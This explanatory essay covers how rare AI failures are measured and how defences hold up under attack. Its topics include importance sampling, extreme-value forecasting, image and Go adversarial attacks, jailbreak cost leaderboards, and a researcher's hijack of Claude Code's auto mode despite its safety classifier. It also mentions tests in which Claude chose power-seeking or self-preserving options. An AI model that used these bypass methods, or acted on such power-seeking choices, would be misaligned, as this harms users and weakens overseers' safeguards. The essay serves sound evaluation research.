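Suppose the proposal makes every failure 1,000 times more likely, which raises the failure rate from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 10. A sample of 500 answers then contains about 50 failures, each with a weight of 1/1,000. The estimate is 50 × 1/1,000 ÷ 500, or 1 in 10,000, with a standard error of about 13%. Ordinary sampling would need about 555,000 answers for the same precision.

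Real proposals change the probabilities of different failures by different amounts. Suppose the true failure rate is 1 in 10,000, split equally between two kinds of failure, and the proposal makes the first kind 2,000 times likelier and the second 1,000 times rarer. A sample of 500 typically contains about 50 failures, all of the first kind, and the estimate is about 1 in 20,000, half the true rate. The second kind appears in about one such sample in 40,000. When it does, its weight of 1,000 pushes the estimate to about 200%, which is impossible for a probability. The method is unbiased, meaning that its estimates average to the true rate over all possible samples. But nearly every evaluator who uses this proposal will get about half the true rate, and the 50 observed failures will make that estimate look precise.

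### The risk of a single query

Angell and colleagues used importance sampling to measure query-level risk. For each of the five models, the table gives the share of the 313 harmful queries that produced at least one harmful answer.

| Model | One answer, always choosing the likeliest next word | 10,000 random answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
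| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The number of answers per query can change which model looks safer. With few answers per query, Llama-3.1-8B responded harmfully to fewer queries than Qwen2.5-7B, but with 1,000 it responded harmfully to more.

This brute-force test took more than 3 million answers per model. To need fewer, Angell and colleagues use an unsafe version of the same model as the proposal. They create it with activation steering, which shifts the model's internal activity while it writes. A stronger shift produces more harmful answers, but the original model would be less likely to write them, so the weights vary more and the estimate gets noisier. To reduce this noise, the unsafe version can write only the first few words and the original model the rest. The two probabilities for the later words are then identical, so only the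 first few words affect the weight. The researchers chose the strength of the shift and the switching point automatically, using a tenth of the queries.

With 1,000 samples per query, the estimates generally agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary answers. The method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than brute force, and 500 samples were enough to estimate risks of around 1 in 10,000. It also worked for made-up facts and excessive agreement with the user, two faults that can appear in answers to harmless questions. The reduction in samples was larger for excessive agreement, which was rarer.

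This comparison leaves out queries for which brute force found no harmful answer, so it doesn't test the method on risks far below 1 in 10,000. Yet some reported estimates are as low as five in a trillion. An estimate that low could be right, but it could also mean that the unsafe version rarely produces the kind of harmful answer the original model would give.

The estimates also depend on the judge, because they measure how often it labels an answer harmful. If the judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000, a safe model will seem to have a risk of 1 in 10,000. If the judge misses some kind of harm, the estimate will leave that harm out, however many samples are taken.

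Activation steering requires access to the model's weights. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) instead describes a method that samples only from the original model. At intervals, the method shifts effort towards partial answers that seem more likely to end in the rare event. A method of this kind might replace one promising partial answer with four copies, each carrying a quarter of its statistical weight, and continue them separately. The reduced weights keep the extra copies from inflating the estimate.

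It is hard to know which beginnings are likely to lead to the event. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) points out that the ideal guide would be the probability of the event given the words so far. But before the first word, this probability is the number the evaluator wants to estimate. The paper therefore guides the search with an imperfect signal, which it keeps separate from the definition of the event.

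Even an exact measure of one query's risk may be a poor guide to the risk of a slightly different query. Angell and colleagues had another model, Grok-3, reword each of 309 of the queries in 25 ways, without trying to get around any safeguards. The rewordings often changed the risk by several orders of magnitude. For Llama-3.1-8B, one query about spreading xenophobia had an estimated risk of about 1 in 8 million, while a plain rewording had a risk of 28%.

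### Forecasting the worst of many queries

Since testers can't try every wording, Jones and colleagues forecast how much the risk of the worst query will rise as the number of queries grows. They use extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of records. Under fairly general conditions, the upper tail of a distribution approaches one of three shapes, whatever the rest of the distribution looks like. If testers know the shape, they can use the highest values in a small sample to estimate how much higher the highest values in a large sample will be.

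Jones and colleagues give each query the score ψ = −ln(−ln p), where p is the probability that the query produces the behaviour in question. They assume that the scores have the tail known as Gumbel, for which

ln P(score > ψ) = aψ + b

when ψ is large. They fit this straight line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it. In terms of p, the line means that ln p shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. For example:

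| Number of queries | Probability for the worst query | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10⁻⁴, or 0.01% | test |
| 1,000 | 10⁻², or 1% | test |
| 10,000 | 10⁻¹, or 10% | forecast |
| 100,000 | 10^(−0.5), or 32% | forecast |

The exponent halves with each tenfold increase in the number of queries. A developer who saw a worst case of 1% (10^-2) among 1,000 test queries would therefore expect about 10% (10^-1) among 10,000 and about 32% (10^-0.5) among 100,000.

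To check such forecasts, the researchers had a model write 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used tests of 100 to 1,000 queries to predict results for larger sets, and compared the method with a simpler one that fits a bell curve to all the scores. The table converts the average errors, which were measured on a logarithmic scale, into factors.

| Quantity forecast | Extreme-value method | Bell curve |
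|---|---|---|
| Probability for the worst query | 50 | 250 |
| Share of queries above a set probability, from 1,000 test queries | 6 | 11,000 |
| Chance of at least one failure if each query is asked once, from 1,000 test queries | 20 | 320 |

The forecasts for the worst query were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when predicting 90,000 queries from 900. If the 72% and the average error of a factor of 50 cover the same forecasts, the remaining 28% must have missed by a factor of at least 3,000 on average. Underestimates give false reassurance about safety. The extreme-value method gave too low a figure in 34% of cases, and the bell curve did so in 72%.

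Most of these tests measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which takes a single run of the model to calculate but misses every other way of giving the same information. In a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers sampled full answers and checked them for a telltale keyword. The forecasts were right 75% of the time about whether the worst query's probability would exceed one half. Angell and colleagues' estimator could replace the fixed-sentence measurement, since it estimates the probability of any answer the judge considers harmful.

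Jones and colleagues also tested behaviour that nobody was trying to provoke. They gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet 100,000 sets of standing instructions, such as those for a sales or medical assistant, and asked multiple-choice questions with power-seeking or self-preserving options. The forecast for the worst instructions was off by 5 percentage points on average. For questions on which none of the tested instructions had made the model favour the bad option, it was off by 14 points.

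The researchers never forecast for more than about 1,000 times as many queries as they had tested. Going from 1,000 test queries to a billion in use would mean extrapolating by a factor of a million, 1,000 times further than they did. The method also assumes that queries in use come from the same source as the test queries, which is false if attackers adapt to the model.

Even when the test queries come from the same source as the queries in use, an estimate based on the ten highest scores can miss a separate kind of failure. Suppose one query in 50,000 contains a phrase that always makes the model fail. A test of 1,000 queries has only a 2% chance of including such a query, and an estimate based on the other scores would not account for it. Among 90,000 queries in use, there is an 83% chance that at least one contains the phrase.

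Angell and colleagues also report accurate forecasts of the worst query's risk, using 30% of their 7,725 reworded queries to predict the other 70%. But they split the rewordings at random, so nearly every original query probably had versions in both parts, which makes the test easier than forecasting for new topics.

### Estimating a failure without finding an example

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) studies how to estimate the probability that a random input produces a particular output, for a model that always gives the same output for the same input. A method that worked for tiny probabilities might help with models that behave well only when they recognize a test. An evaluator could define a distribution broad enough to include any input the model might receive in use, and estimate the probability of a catastrophic action over the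 whole distribution.

Their experiments were much simpler. They used three small transformers, with one, two and four layers, and eight kinds of random input, such as strings of hexadecimal characters, fragments of Python code and unrelated English words. The model counted as failing when it chose a particular next token. They picked tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000, as measured over 4.3 billion runs. Each estimation method had about 65,000 runs, too few for most of these tokens to appear even once in ordinary sampling.

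Two of the methods use importance sampling and search for inputs that make the token more likely. One adjusts each position in the input independently, and the other considers combinations of tokens. Two other methods use activation extrapolation, which runs the model on ordinary random inputs, records its internal activity just before the output, and extrapolates from that activity to the tail of the distribution.

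The better extrapolation method splits each record of internal activity into two uncorrelated parts and combines every first part with every second part, which turns 65,536 records into 4.3 billion artificial ones. Suppose the token appears only when both parts are unusually large, and each is that large once in 10,000 runs. The records would contain about 6.5 large values of each part, but almost certainly no run with both. Recombining them gives about 43 artificial records with both, an estimated probability of 1 in 100 million. This estimate is correct if the parts are independent, but if they tend to be large together, the true probability is higher.

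Wu and Hilton score an estimate E of a true probability P with the loss P/E − ln(P/E) − 1. The loss is 0 for a perfect estimate, 1.4 for one ten times too high and 6.7 for one ten times too low. The table shows the average loss over the eight kinds of input.

| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling, independent positions | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| Importance sampling, combinations | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |
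| Extrapolation by recombining records | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| Extrapolation with a bell curve | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| Best constant guess | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |

Importance sampling performed best on all three models, and accounting for combinations mattered more in the largest one. Still, an estimator whose estimates were all about 11 times too high would have a loss of 1.48. Single tokens are also far simpler than the failures that worry evaluators, which usually involve long answers or a series of actions.

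Wu and Hilton nevertheless see more promise in extrapolation because of its potential use in training. A developer could adjust a model's weights to lower the estimated probability of a failure. If the estimate comes from importance sampling, this is essentially adversarial training, which leaves in place any failures that the search missed. Training on an estimate from extrapolation could in principle make a failure less likely even if nobody has found an example of it.

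In their example, a model computes SHA-256, a cryptographic function that turns any input into a scrambled 256-bit number. Finding an input that gives a chosen output is infeasible, but the probability of that output is easy to estimate as 2⁻²⁵⁶ by treating the function's outputs as random.

### Scoring the estimates

Wu and Hilton scored estimates with a loss that is infinite when the estimate is zero, and their importance-sampling methods often gave zero. They therefore adjusted every method's estimates with a curve fitted to the true probabilities before scoring them. An evaluator of a real model couldn't make this adjustment, because it requires the true probabilities that the evaluator is trying to find.

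Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, published in July, propose a loss that needs no such adjustment:

∫ |t − P| / (t + c)^α dt, over the interval between the true probability P and the estimate.

The small constant c keeps the loss finite when the estimate is zero. The exponent α sets how much worse an underestimate is than an overestimate. When c is 0, setting α to 2 gives Wu and Hilton's loss, and setting it to 1.5 penalizes estimates that are ten times too low and ten times too high equally. Whatever the setting, a method minimizes its expected loss by reporting its actual best estimate.

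Parulekar and Liu repeated Wu and Hilton's experiment with a new method that also works on internal activity. The method breaks the rare event into a series of less rare steps. For example, an event with a probability of 1 in 10,000 can be split into four steps with a probability of 1 in 10 each. At every step, the method keeps the records closest to producing the target token and varies them at random to get new ones.

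With α at 1.5, the new method beat the importance-sampling methods and the recombination method on the one-layer and four-layer models, and tied with recombination on the two-layer model. With α at 2, recombination did better than the new method, because it tends to overestimate and this loss penalises underestimates more. The ranking therefore depends on whether false reassurance or a false alarm is worse. False reassurance is usually worse when the failure would be catastrophic, which favours a method that tends to overestimate. But that tendency doesn't guarantee an upper bound, and the method can still underestimate for a particular token.

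The new method varies the records according to a distribution fitted to the model's usual internal activity, and this distribution may fit poorly in the tail. Parulekar and Liu traced some severe underestimates, especially on hexadecimal strings, to this poor fit.

### Working from the weights

Hilton and other researchers at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) want to estimate rare failures by analysing a network's weights instead of sampling its behaviour. *Competing with sampling*, a 2025 ARC post, gives an example. Suppose a catastrophe requires three conditions, each with a probability of one in a million, and an analysis of the network shows that they are independent. The probability of a catastrophe is then 10⁻¹⁸. Seeing one by sampling would take about 10¹⁸ runs, but measuring the three conditions separately takes about 3 million. If the analysis were wrong and the conditions always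 occurred together, a catastrophe would be a trillion times more likely.

ARC conjectures that every network has an explanation, not much longer than the network itself, with which this kind of analysis could match the accuracy of sampling for the same amount of computation. A program might be able to use the explanation even if people couldn't understand it. ARC hopes the analysis would do much better than sampling on trained networks, which have a lot of structure.

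So far it has succeeded with much simpler networks. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) studies plain layered networks with random weights and inputs drawn from a bell curve. Its method carries an approximate probability distribution through the network, instead of the limits used in interval propagation. It starts with the means and correlations of the inputs and calculates how each layer changes them. For instance, if a ReLU's input follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, its average output can be calculated without sampling as 1/√(2π), or about 0.40. More accurate versions also track how far the distribution departs from a bell curve.

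For networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, the method was in some cases more than 100 times as efficient as sampling, measured in arithmetic operations. Wu and colleagues also tested it on rare events, by estimating how often a value inside the network exceeds a high threshold. With as much computation as 5,695 ordinary samples require, the typical error was below 30% even for events as rare as about 1 in 570,000. With the same computation, sampling has a larger typical error than guessing zero for any event rarer than about 1 in 5,700. The theoretical results concern the average error over many random networks, so they don't guarantee an accurate estimate for any particular network.

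The advantage shrinks as networks get deeper, and with eight hidden layers the most detailed version did worse than sampling. The programs are also often slower than sampling in practice, because nobody has optimized them for the hardware. Training is the biggest obstacle. Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* explains that the method tracks only the simplest departures from a bell curve, while training can make specific, more complicated ones important. The estimator would need information about which of these to track.

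In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (June 2026), an ARC researcher lists other gaps in the method. It needs a mathematical description of the inputs, but developers have only examples of what people type. It also needs a definition of which outcomes count as catastrophic. The weights alone may not be enough, because cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled until its code reveals nothing beyond its behaviour. ARC therefore plans to observe a network throughout training and record each structure as it forms. The researcher admits that ARC doesn't yet fully understand any non-trivial example of turning such structure into advice.

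ARC's executive director, who returned to the post in August 2026, thinks good explanations of neural networks very likely exist, but sees a less than 50% chance that finding them is practical. In *Returning to ARC*, the director estimates that ARC has about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI systems make its researchers' work obsolete.

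## What does it show when attackers fail to break a system?

Accuracy under attack is an upper bound on worst-case accuracy, because the attack may miss inputs on which the model fails. Adding another attack can lower this bound but never raise it. Suppose a model correctly classifies 700 of 1,000 images under one attack, 720 under another, and 650 under both. Its worst-case accuracy on those images is then at most 65%, whereas the stronger attack alone gave a bound of 70%.

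The software developer Willison (2026) discussed a public challenge in which 6,000 attempts failed to extract a secret from an assistant built on Claude Opus 4.6. If the attempts were independent, the rule of three puts the success rate of similar attempts below 0.05%, with 95% confidence. As Willison pointed out, this doesn't guarantee that the next person will fail. A failed attack is stronger evidence of security when the attacker knew how the defence worked, had plenty of time or computing power, and designed the attack for that defence. Researchers call a test with such attacks an adaptive evaluation.

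### Image defences that fell to adaptive attacks

In 2018, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences for image classifiers that had just appeared at a leading conference (*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*). Their designers had reported that the defences withstood an attacker with full access to the network. Standard attacks follow the gradient, which shows how to change an image to make the loss rise fastest. Seven of the nine defences made the gradient useless without removing the adversarial examples. Attacks designed for those seven broke six completely and one partly. The other two defences relied on adversarial training.

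By 2020 most designers knew that they should try adaptive attacks, and many did. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues still got past all thirteen defences they chose for *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*. They found no single method that worked on all of them, so they had to tailor each attack to its defence. A team that has just built a defence also has little to gain from spending months breaking it.

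Croce and Hein tried to make it routine to test models against at least a minimum set of attacks. Their AutoAttack (2020) is a fixed suite of four attacks that needs no tuning, and an image counts as robust only if the model classifies it correctly under all four. They ran it on more than 50 published models. In all but one case, accuracy under attack was lower than the original paper had reported, often by more than ten percentage points.

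RobustBench, a public leaderboard that started the same year, ranks image classifiers by their accuracy under AutoAttack. Because AutoAttack is a fixed suite that doesn't adapt to the defence, the organizers exclude some kinds of defence that it can't test reliably, such as those that make random choices when classifying an image. They also accept results from anyone who finds a stronger attack on a listed model.

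### Three-quarters under attack, one-third with proof

On CIFAR-10 with a perturbation size of 8/255, the best empirical robust accuracy was about 66% in late 2020. In 2024, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues reached 73.7% with a network that labels 93.7% of unaltered images correctly. MeanSparse, a modification of their network, raised the robust accuracy to 75.3%. The certified network described earlier had 35.5% certified accuracy at the same perturbation size.

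The two figures, about 40 points apart, belong to different networks, so they aren't lower and upper bounds on the worst-case accuracy of a single network. The certified network's worst-case accuracy can't be much above 35.5%. For the other network, 75.3% is only an upper bound, and the network is far too large for current verifiers to prove a lower bound close to that. It is probably still the more robust of the two, because stronger attacks since 2020 have usually lowered the AutoAttack results of adversarially trained networks only slightly. But this is a judgement from experience, and the history of image defences is a reason to be cautious about it.

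Perfect robustness at 8/255 may not be a sensible target. Bartoldson and colleagues estimated that people would get only about 90% of the attacked images right, because some of the changes make a small, blurry photograph look like something else.

### Superhuman Go programs

Board games make the difference between average and worst-case performance unusually clear, because nobody disputes who won. KataGo, a free program for the board game Go, plays better than any human professional. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a second program only to beat KataGo, using less than 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. The second program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings.

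Amateurs easily beat the attacking program at Go. It beats KataGo by steering the game into a kind of position that KataGo misjudges. The same approach worked against other strong Go programs without further training. One of the researchers, a good amateur player, learned the approach and beat superhuman programs without a computer's help.

KataGo had played many millions of games against itself without correcting this flaw. Its usual opponents, including its own earlier versions, almost never created the position, so it had almost no effect on the average.

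KataGo's developers then added such positions to its training. Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested the result, along with two defences of their own, in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). They attacked each defended program with a newly trained opponent:

| Defence | Win rate of the new attacker |
|---|---|
| Training on examples of the known weakness | 91% |
| Repeated rounds of attack and retraining | 81% |
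| A different type of network (a vision transformer) | 78% |

Retraining the Go programs did help against the attacks the defenders already had. An evaluator who tested only with the old attacker could have concluded that the problem was nearly solved. Most of the new attacks were variations on the old one, so the defended programs had learned to handle particular examples but not the general idea. Go also has fixed rules, perfect scoring and unlimited practice games, none of which are available to someone defending a language model.

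### Old attacks on new defences

Defences for language models have failed much as earlier defences for image models did. *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025) re-tested twelve defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. The original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of them. Attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve, and people competing for prizes got past all of them.

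A benchmark with a fixed list of attacks can't measure this kind of failure, but it can compare models under equal conditions. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open-weight models by applying eleven known attacks to 264 harmful prompts. The attacks raised the share of unsafe answers from 11.08% to 18.65%. The increase was largest for violent crime, from 1.56% to 16.67%. So models that almost always refuse a plain request can still be easy to jailbreak.

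Three of the larger models gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than without it. They may have recognized the attacks, but Maple and colleagues say the models may also have failed to understand the altered prompts. If so, the attacks failed because the models weren't capable enough, and more capable successors might comply.

The absolute percentages are hard to trust. On a set of answers labelled by people, the automated judge missed 16.4% of the unsafe answers and wrongly flagged 37.9% of the safe ones. If it had wrongly flagged safe answers equally often in the benchmark, it would have flagged at least 37.9% of all answers, even if every model had been safe. It flagged only 18.65%, so its error rates in the benchmark must have been different, by an unknown amount. Maple and colleagues advise against reading the rates as precise estimates and put more weight on the relative grades.

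### What does a jailbreak cost?

If an attacker with enough time usually gets through, the effort required is a more useful measure than a pass or a fail. FAR.AI, a nonprofit that also took part in the Go research, estimates that effort in dollars. In July 2026, *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) tested four leading models with requests for help with cyberattacks and with chemical, biological, nuclear and other weapons.

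Here, a jailbreak counts as universal if it works on more than 75% of the harmful requests in at least one of five risk domains. Such a jailbreak is more dangerous than a lucky success on one request, because an attacker can reuse it for the many questions that a real project involves. FAR.AI built its jailbreaks by combining publicly known elements, 1,000 times at random and 500 times with expert guidance.

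| Model | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random tries | Universal jailbreaks in 500 expert-guided tries | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |

For Gemini 3.1 Pro, 1.8% of the random tries were universal jailbreaks, compared with 46% of the expert-guided ones. The models and building blocks were the same, so the whole difference came from the attacker's expertise.

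The figures in the last column mean different things. The first two are estimates based on jailbreaks that FAR.AI found. The $14,000 is a statistical lower limit from a test that found none, so a longer test with the same result would have produced a higher figure without any change to the models. The limit also applies only to someone who searches at random with FAR.AI's toolkit. By the rule of three, 1,000 random tries without a success show that fewer than 0.3% of the toolkit's combinations are universal jailbreaks. The toolkit allows more than 100 million combinations, so up to about 300,000 could still work.

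FAR.AI also left out every method that adapts an attack to the target's answers. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) therefore warns that the result for the two strongest models is "not a certificate of safety". The organization treats the test as a minimum standard. Models that fail it are open to attacks that their competitors already block, but those that pass may still be open to other attacks. The results support the comparison between the models much better than they support the claim that the two that passed are secure.

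### Hours of expert time

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models before and after release, measures how long its own specialists need to find a universal jailbreak. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) compares two models released six months apart. Finding a universal jailbreak took about 10 minutes for the first model and more than seven hours for the second, roughly 40 times as long. The institute had still broken every model it had tested.

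The time needed to break a model depends on the type of request, because developers don't protect everything equally. One model took about five hours to break for a narrow class of biological requests and about 10 minutes for other harmful ones. Breaking the latest models from different developers took from about half an hour to five hours. Davies attributes most of the improvement to targeted investment in safeguards, since more capable models were only slightly harder to break.

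The measure also depends on who is attacking. The 10-minute jailbreak used a public attack that the team already knew, and inventing it would have taken them longer. After a team spends seven hours finding a new attack, the next person with access to it may need only minutes. Davies, who calls the metric rough, reports that attackers have become more sophisticated each time defences improved. Seven hours is therefore how long one skilled team needed at one moment, and that time can fall even if the model doesn't change.

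Public contests show that attackers' success varies widely. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports a challenge in November 2026 in which 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts to break current models. Only 1,179 people, about a quarter, succeeded, but together they produced 157,308 breaks. The average success rate of 2.8% per attempt therefore does not describe the typical participant, who never succeeded, or the best ones. All 24 ranked models were broken, at rates ranging from 0.3% of attempts for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

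### Success against the number of attempts

A success rate for one attempt is a poor measure of the risk from an attacker who can make thousands. WorkOS's *AI agent governance* (2026) quotes figures from Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface without extra safeguards, an adaptive attacker succeeded 17.8% of the time on the first attempt and 78.6% by the 200th. In a restricted coding environment, none of the 200 attempts against the same model succeeded. According to VentureBeat, OpenAI and Google didn't publish comparable figures by number of attempts when that card came out.

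If each attempt had succeeded independently with a 17.8% chance, the attacker would have reached 78.6% after about eight attempts. It took 200 because some targets are much harder than others. The attacker breaks the easy ones right away, so further attempts go mostly to the harder ones that remain.

*Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) models the simplest kind of persistent attack, in which an attacker retries the same request with random variations. Each request has its own probability r of success per try, where success means getting a harmful answer. The expected share of requests broken within N tries is therefore a pass@k score with k = N.

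Biroli found that the logarithm of r roughly follows a bell curve across requests. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, the fitted curve has a median r of about 1.2%, and one standard deviation multiplies or divides r by about 5.8. The middle column below follows from those values. The right-hand column assumes the same average success rate on the first try, but with the same r for every request.

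| Tries per request | Requests broken, with varying r | Requests broken, with equal r |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 10 | 24% | 40% |
| 100 | 63% | 99% |
| 1,000 | 93% | nearly 100% |
| 10,000 | 99.6% | nearly 100% |

Earlier studies had fitted a power law to such results, which implies that each tenfold increase in tries divides the share of unbroken requests by about the same factor. In Biroli's model, the factor grows. The unbroken share falls from 37% at 100 tries to 7% at 1,000, a factor of about 5, and then to 0.4% at 10,000, a factor of about 17. Someone who extended the earlier trend as a power law would expect more than 1% of requests to remain unbroken after 10,000 tries, and so would overestimate the system's safety.

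Biroli fitted the curves on up to 100 variations per request and checked them against tests with 10,000 variations. The predictions held on five models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, but they cover only independent retries. An attacker who learns from each refusal can do better, and Biroli's model gives no limit on how much better.

### None of 720, then ten of fifteen

Two tests of the coding agent Claude Code in summer 2026 seem to contradict each other. In its auto mode, a classifier checks the agent's actions and blocks risky ones, so the user doesn't have to approve each step. Before making this mode the default, Anthropic commissioned an outside company, Trajectory Labs, to test it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes 72 scenarios with prompt injections, each run ten times. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet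 5.

Later in August, the security researcher Johann Rehberger got the agent, running Opus 5 in auto mode, to execute an attacker's code. The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code* reports that three variants of the attack, run five times each, succeeded 60% to 80% of the time. Crosley's *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* gives the counts as three, three and four out of five.

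If all the runs were independent, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 3/720, or 0.42%, on each model's success rate in the first test. If the ten runs of a scenario always had the same outcome, there were only 72 trials, and the limit is 4.1%. In the second test, ten successes in 15 runs give a 95% confidence interval of 38% to 88%, with the three variants pooled. Chance cannot reasonably explain the gap between the two ranges.

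The two results can differ because they measure different things. The first limit applies to attacks drawn from the same source as the 72 scenarios. Trajectory Labs had optimized those attacks against Claude Opus 4.7, an older model not included in the test, and then used them unchanged. Rehberger designed an attack for the system under test and reported how often the finished attack worked.

Rehberger's attack also differed in kind from the 72 scenarios, which relied on planted instructions that the agent might follow. Willison (2026) accepted a reader's point that the agent in Rehberger's attack never obeyed instructions from the attacker's website. It was misled by the environment it was working in. A test made up entirely of prompt injections, however large, puts no upper limit on how well other kinds of attack could work.

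If Trajectory Labs had included Rehberger's attack as a 73rd scenario and it had worked two-thirds of the time, the overall success rate would have been only about 0.9%.

The commissioned test was also a weak test of auto mode, because the attacks rarely succeeded even without it. With auto mode off and no other safeguards in place, they succeeded against Anthropic's latest models only 0.09% of the time on average, or about two successes in 2,160 attempts if the average covers the same three models. The test is still decent evidence that Anthropic's models resist attacks of this type, since 5.83% of the attacks succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's comparable mode.

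Another result in Anthropic's announcement is more informative about the classifier. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions to find out where the classifier failed. Anthropic strengthened it, and Apollo tested it again, partly on attacks that Anthropic had never seen. The share of attacks that the classifier missed fell from 12% to 7%.

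Rehberger called the success rates "representative for a motivated attack, but not comprehensive", and 15 runs can't show how often other attackers would succeed. One working attack would refute a claim that auto mode stops all attacks, but Anthropic hadn't made that claim. Anthropic said in its announcement that auto mode doesn't eliminate risk, and according to Rehberger, the company replied that the mode is a convenience feature with no security guarantee.

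## Can outputs be guaranteed when the model cannot?

A user can check each of a model's outputs against a specification and discard the ones that fail, even without a proof about the model itself. The guarantee then depends on the checker and the specification, not on how reliable the model is.

### Mathematical proofs

Formal mathematics is the clearest case. A proof assistant such as Lean has a precise language for mathematical statements and proofs. Its checker accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms and earlier results by fixed rules. Finding a proof can take enormous effort, but Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) note in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* that a few hundred lines of human-written code are enough for a checker.

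A sound checker rejects every invalid proof, so a model's mistakes waste time but don't lead to false theorems. Suppose only 1% of a model's attempts at a proof are valid. If the attempts are independent, there is a 95% chance that at least one of 300 is valid. For this kind of task, pass@300 is a fair measure of the model.

One of the achievements in Anthropic's launch announcement for Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 was formalizing the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which means rewriting a known proof in a form that a checker can verify. The theorem itself is short:

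For all whole numbers a, b, c ≥ 1 and n ≥ 3, aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ.

Users can rely on the result without following the long proof, as long as someone confirms that the formal statement means this. Suppose the statement were instead that for all a, b and c there is some n ≥ 3 for which aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ. That is easy to prove. If a and b are both smaller than c, then (a/c)ⁿ + (b/c)ⁿ shrinks as n grows, so it can equal 1 for at most one n. If either is at least as large as c, the two sides are never equal. A checker would rightly accept this proof, even though it proves the wrong theorem.

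Fermat's Last Theorem involves only whole numbers and powers, so a mathematician can check the statement in minutes. Other theorems depend on many layers of definitions, and a mistake in any of them can change what the theorem means.

### Software contracts

Programs can also come with proofs. A function is a named part of a program, and its contract consists mainly of a precondition that must hold when the function starts and a postcondition that must hold when it finishes. In *CONVER* (Pirzada, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a language model writes contracts for existing C programs, and a conventional verifier checks whether they hold. The same checks would work on programs written by AI.

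Suppose a banking program must never let a balance fall below zero. Its withdrawal function refuses any withdrawal larger than the balance. The verifier checks whether the function's code meets its contract, and whether the contract is enough to prove the requirement for the whole program.

| Proposed postcondition | Does the function meet it? | Does it prove the requirement? |
|---|---|---|
| The new balance is above zero | No, a customer can withdraw everything | Yes |
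| The new balance is no higher than the old one | Yes | No, it allows negative balances |
| The new balance is between zero and the old one | Yes | Yes |

If the first check fails, the language model tries a looser contract, and if the second fails, it tries a stricter one. If the method hasn't succeeded within ten rounds, it stops and reports no conclusion. A bad contract can waste time but can't produce a false proof if the verifier is sound.

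The requirement itself can still be too weak. A function that emptied the account at every withdrawal would satisfy the last contract in the table and never produce a negative balance.

Pirzada and colleagues report these success rates:

| Programs | Number | Verified |
|---|---|---|
| Simple C programs | 45 | 82–96% |
| Simple programs from a suite based on the Lingua Franca modelling language | 17 | 82–88% |
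| Harder programs translated from Lingua Franca | 24 | 67% |
| Programs with recursion or many loops | 11 | 55–64% |
| Parsers for the certificates that identify websites | 6 | 33–50% |

The rate is lowest for the parsers, though there were only six. They are security-critical, so a proof would be most valuable for them.

A failure in this table means the method didn't prove the program correct, not that the program has a bug. The verifier may run out of time, crash or be unable to read a contract. It may also find a real counterexample to a contract that the language model got wrong. Pirzada and colleagues sort these cases so that a crash doesn't lead the language model to rewrite a good contract. Loops are a particular problem because the verifier normally follows them only up to a fixed number of repetitions. To cover any number of repetitions, the language model has to supply a statement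 that stays true after each one, and the verifier then proves that statement by induction.

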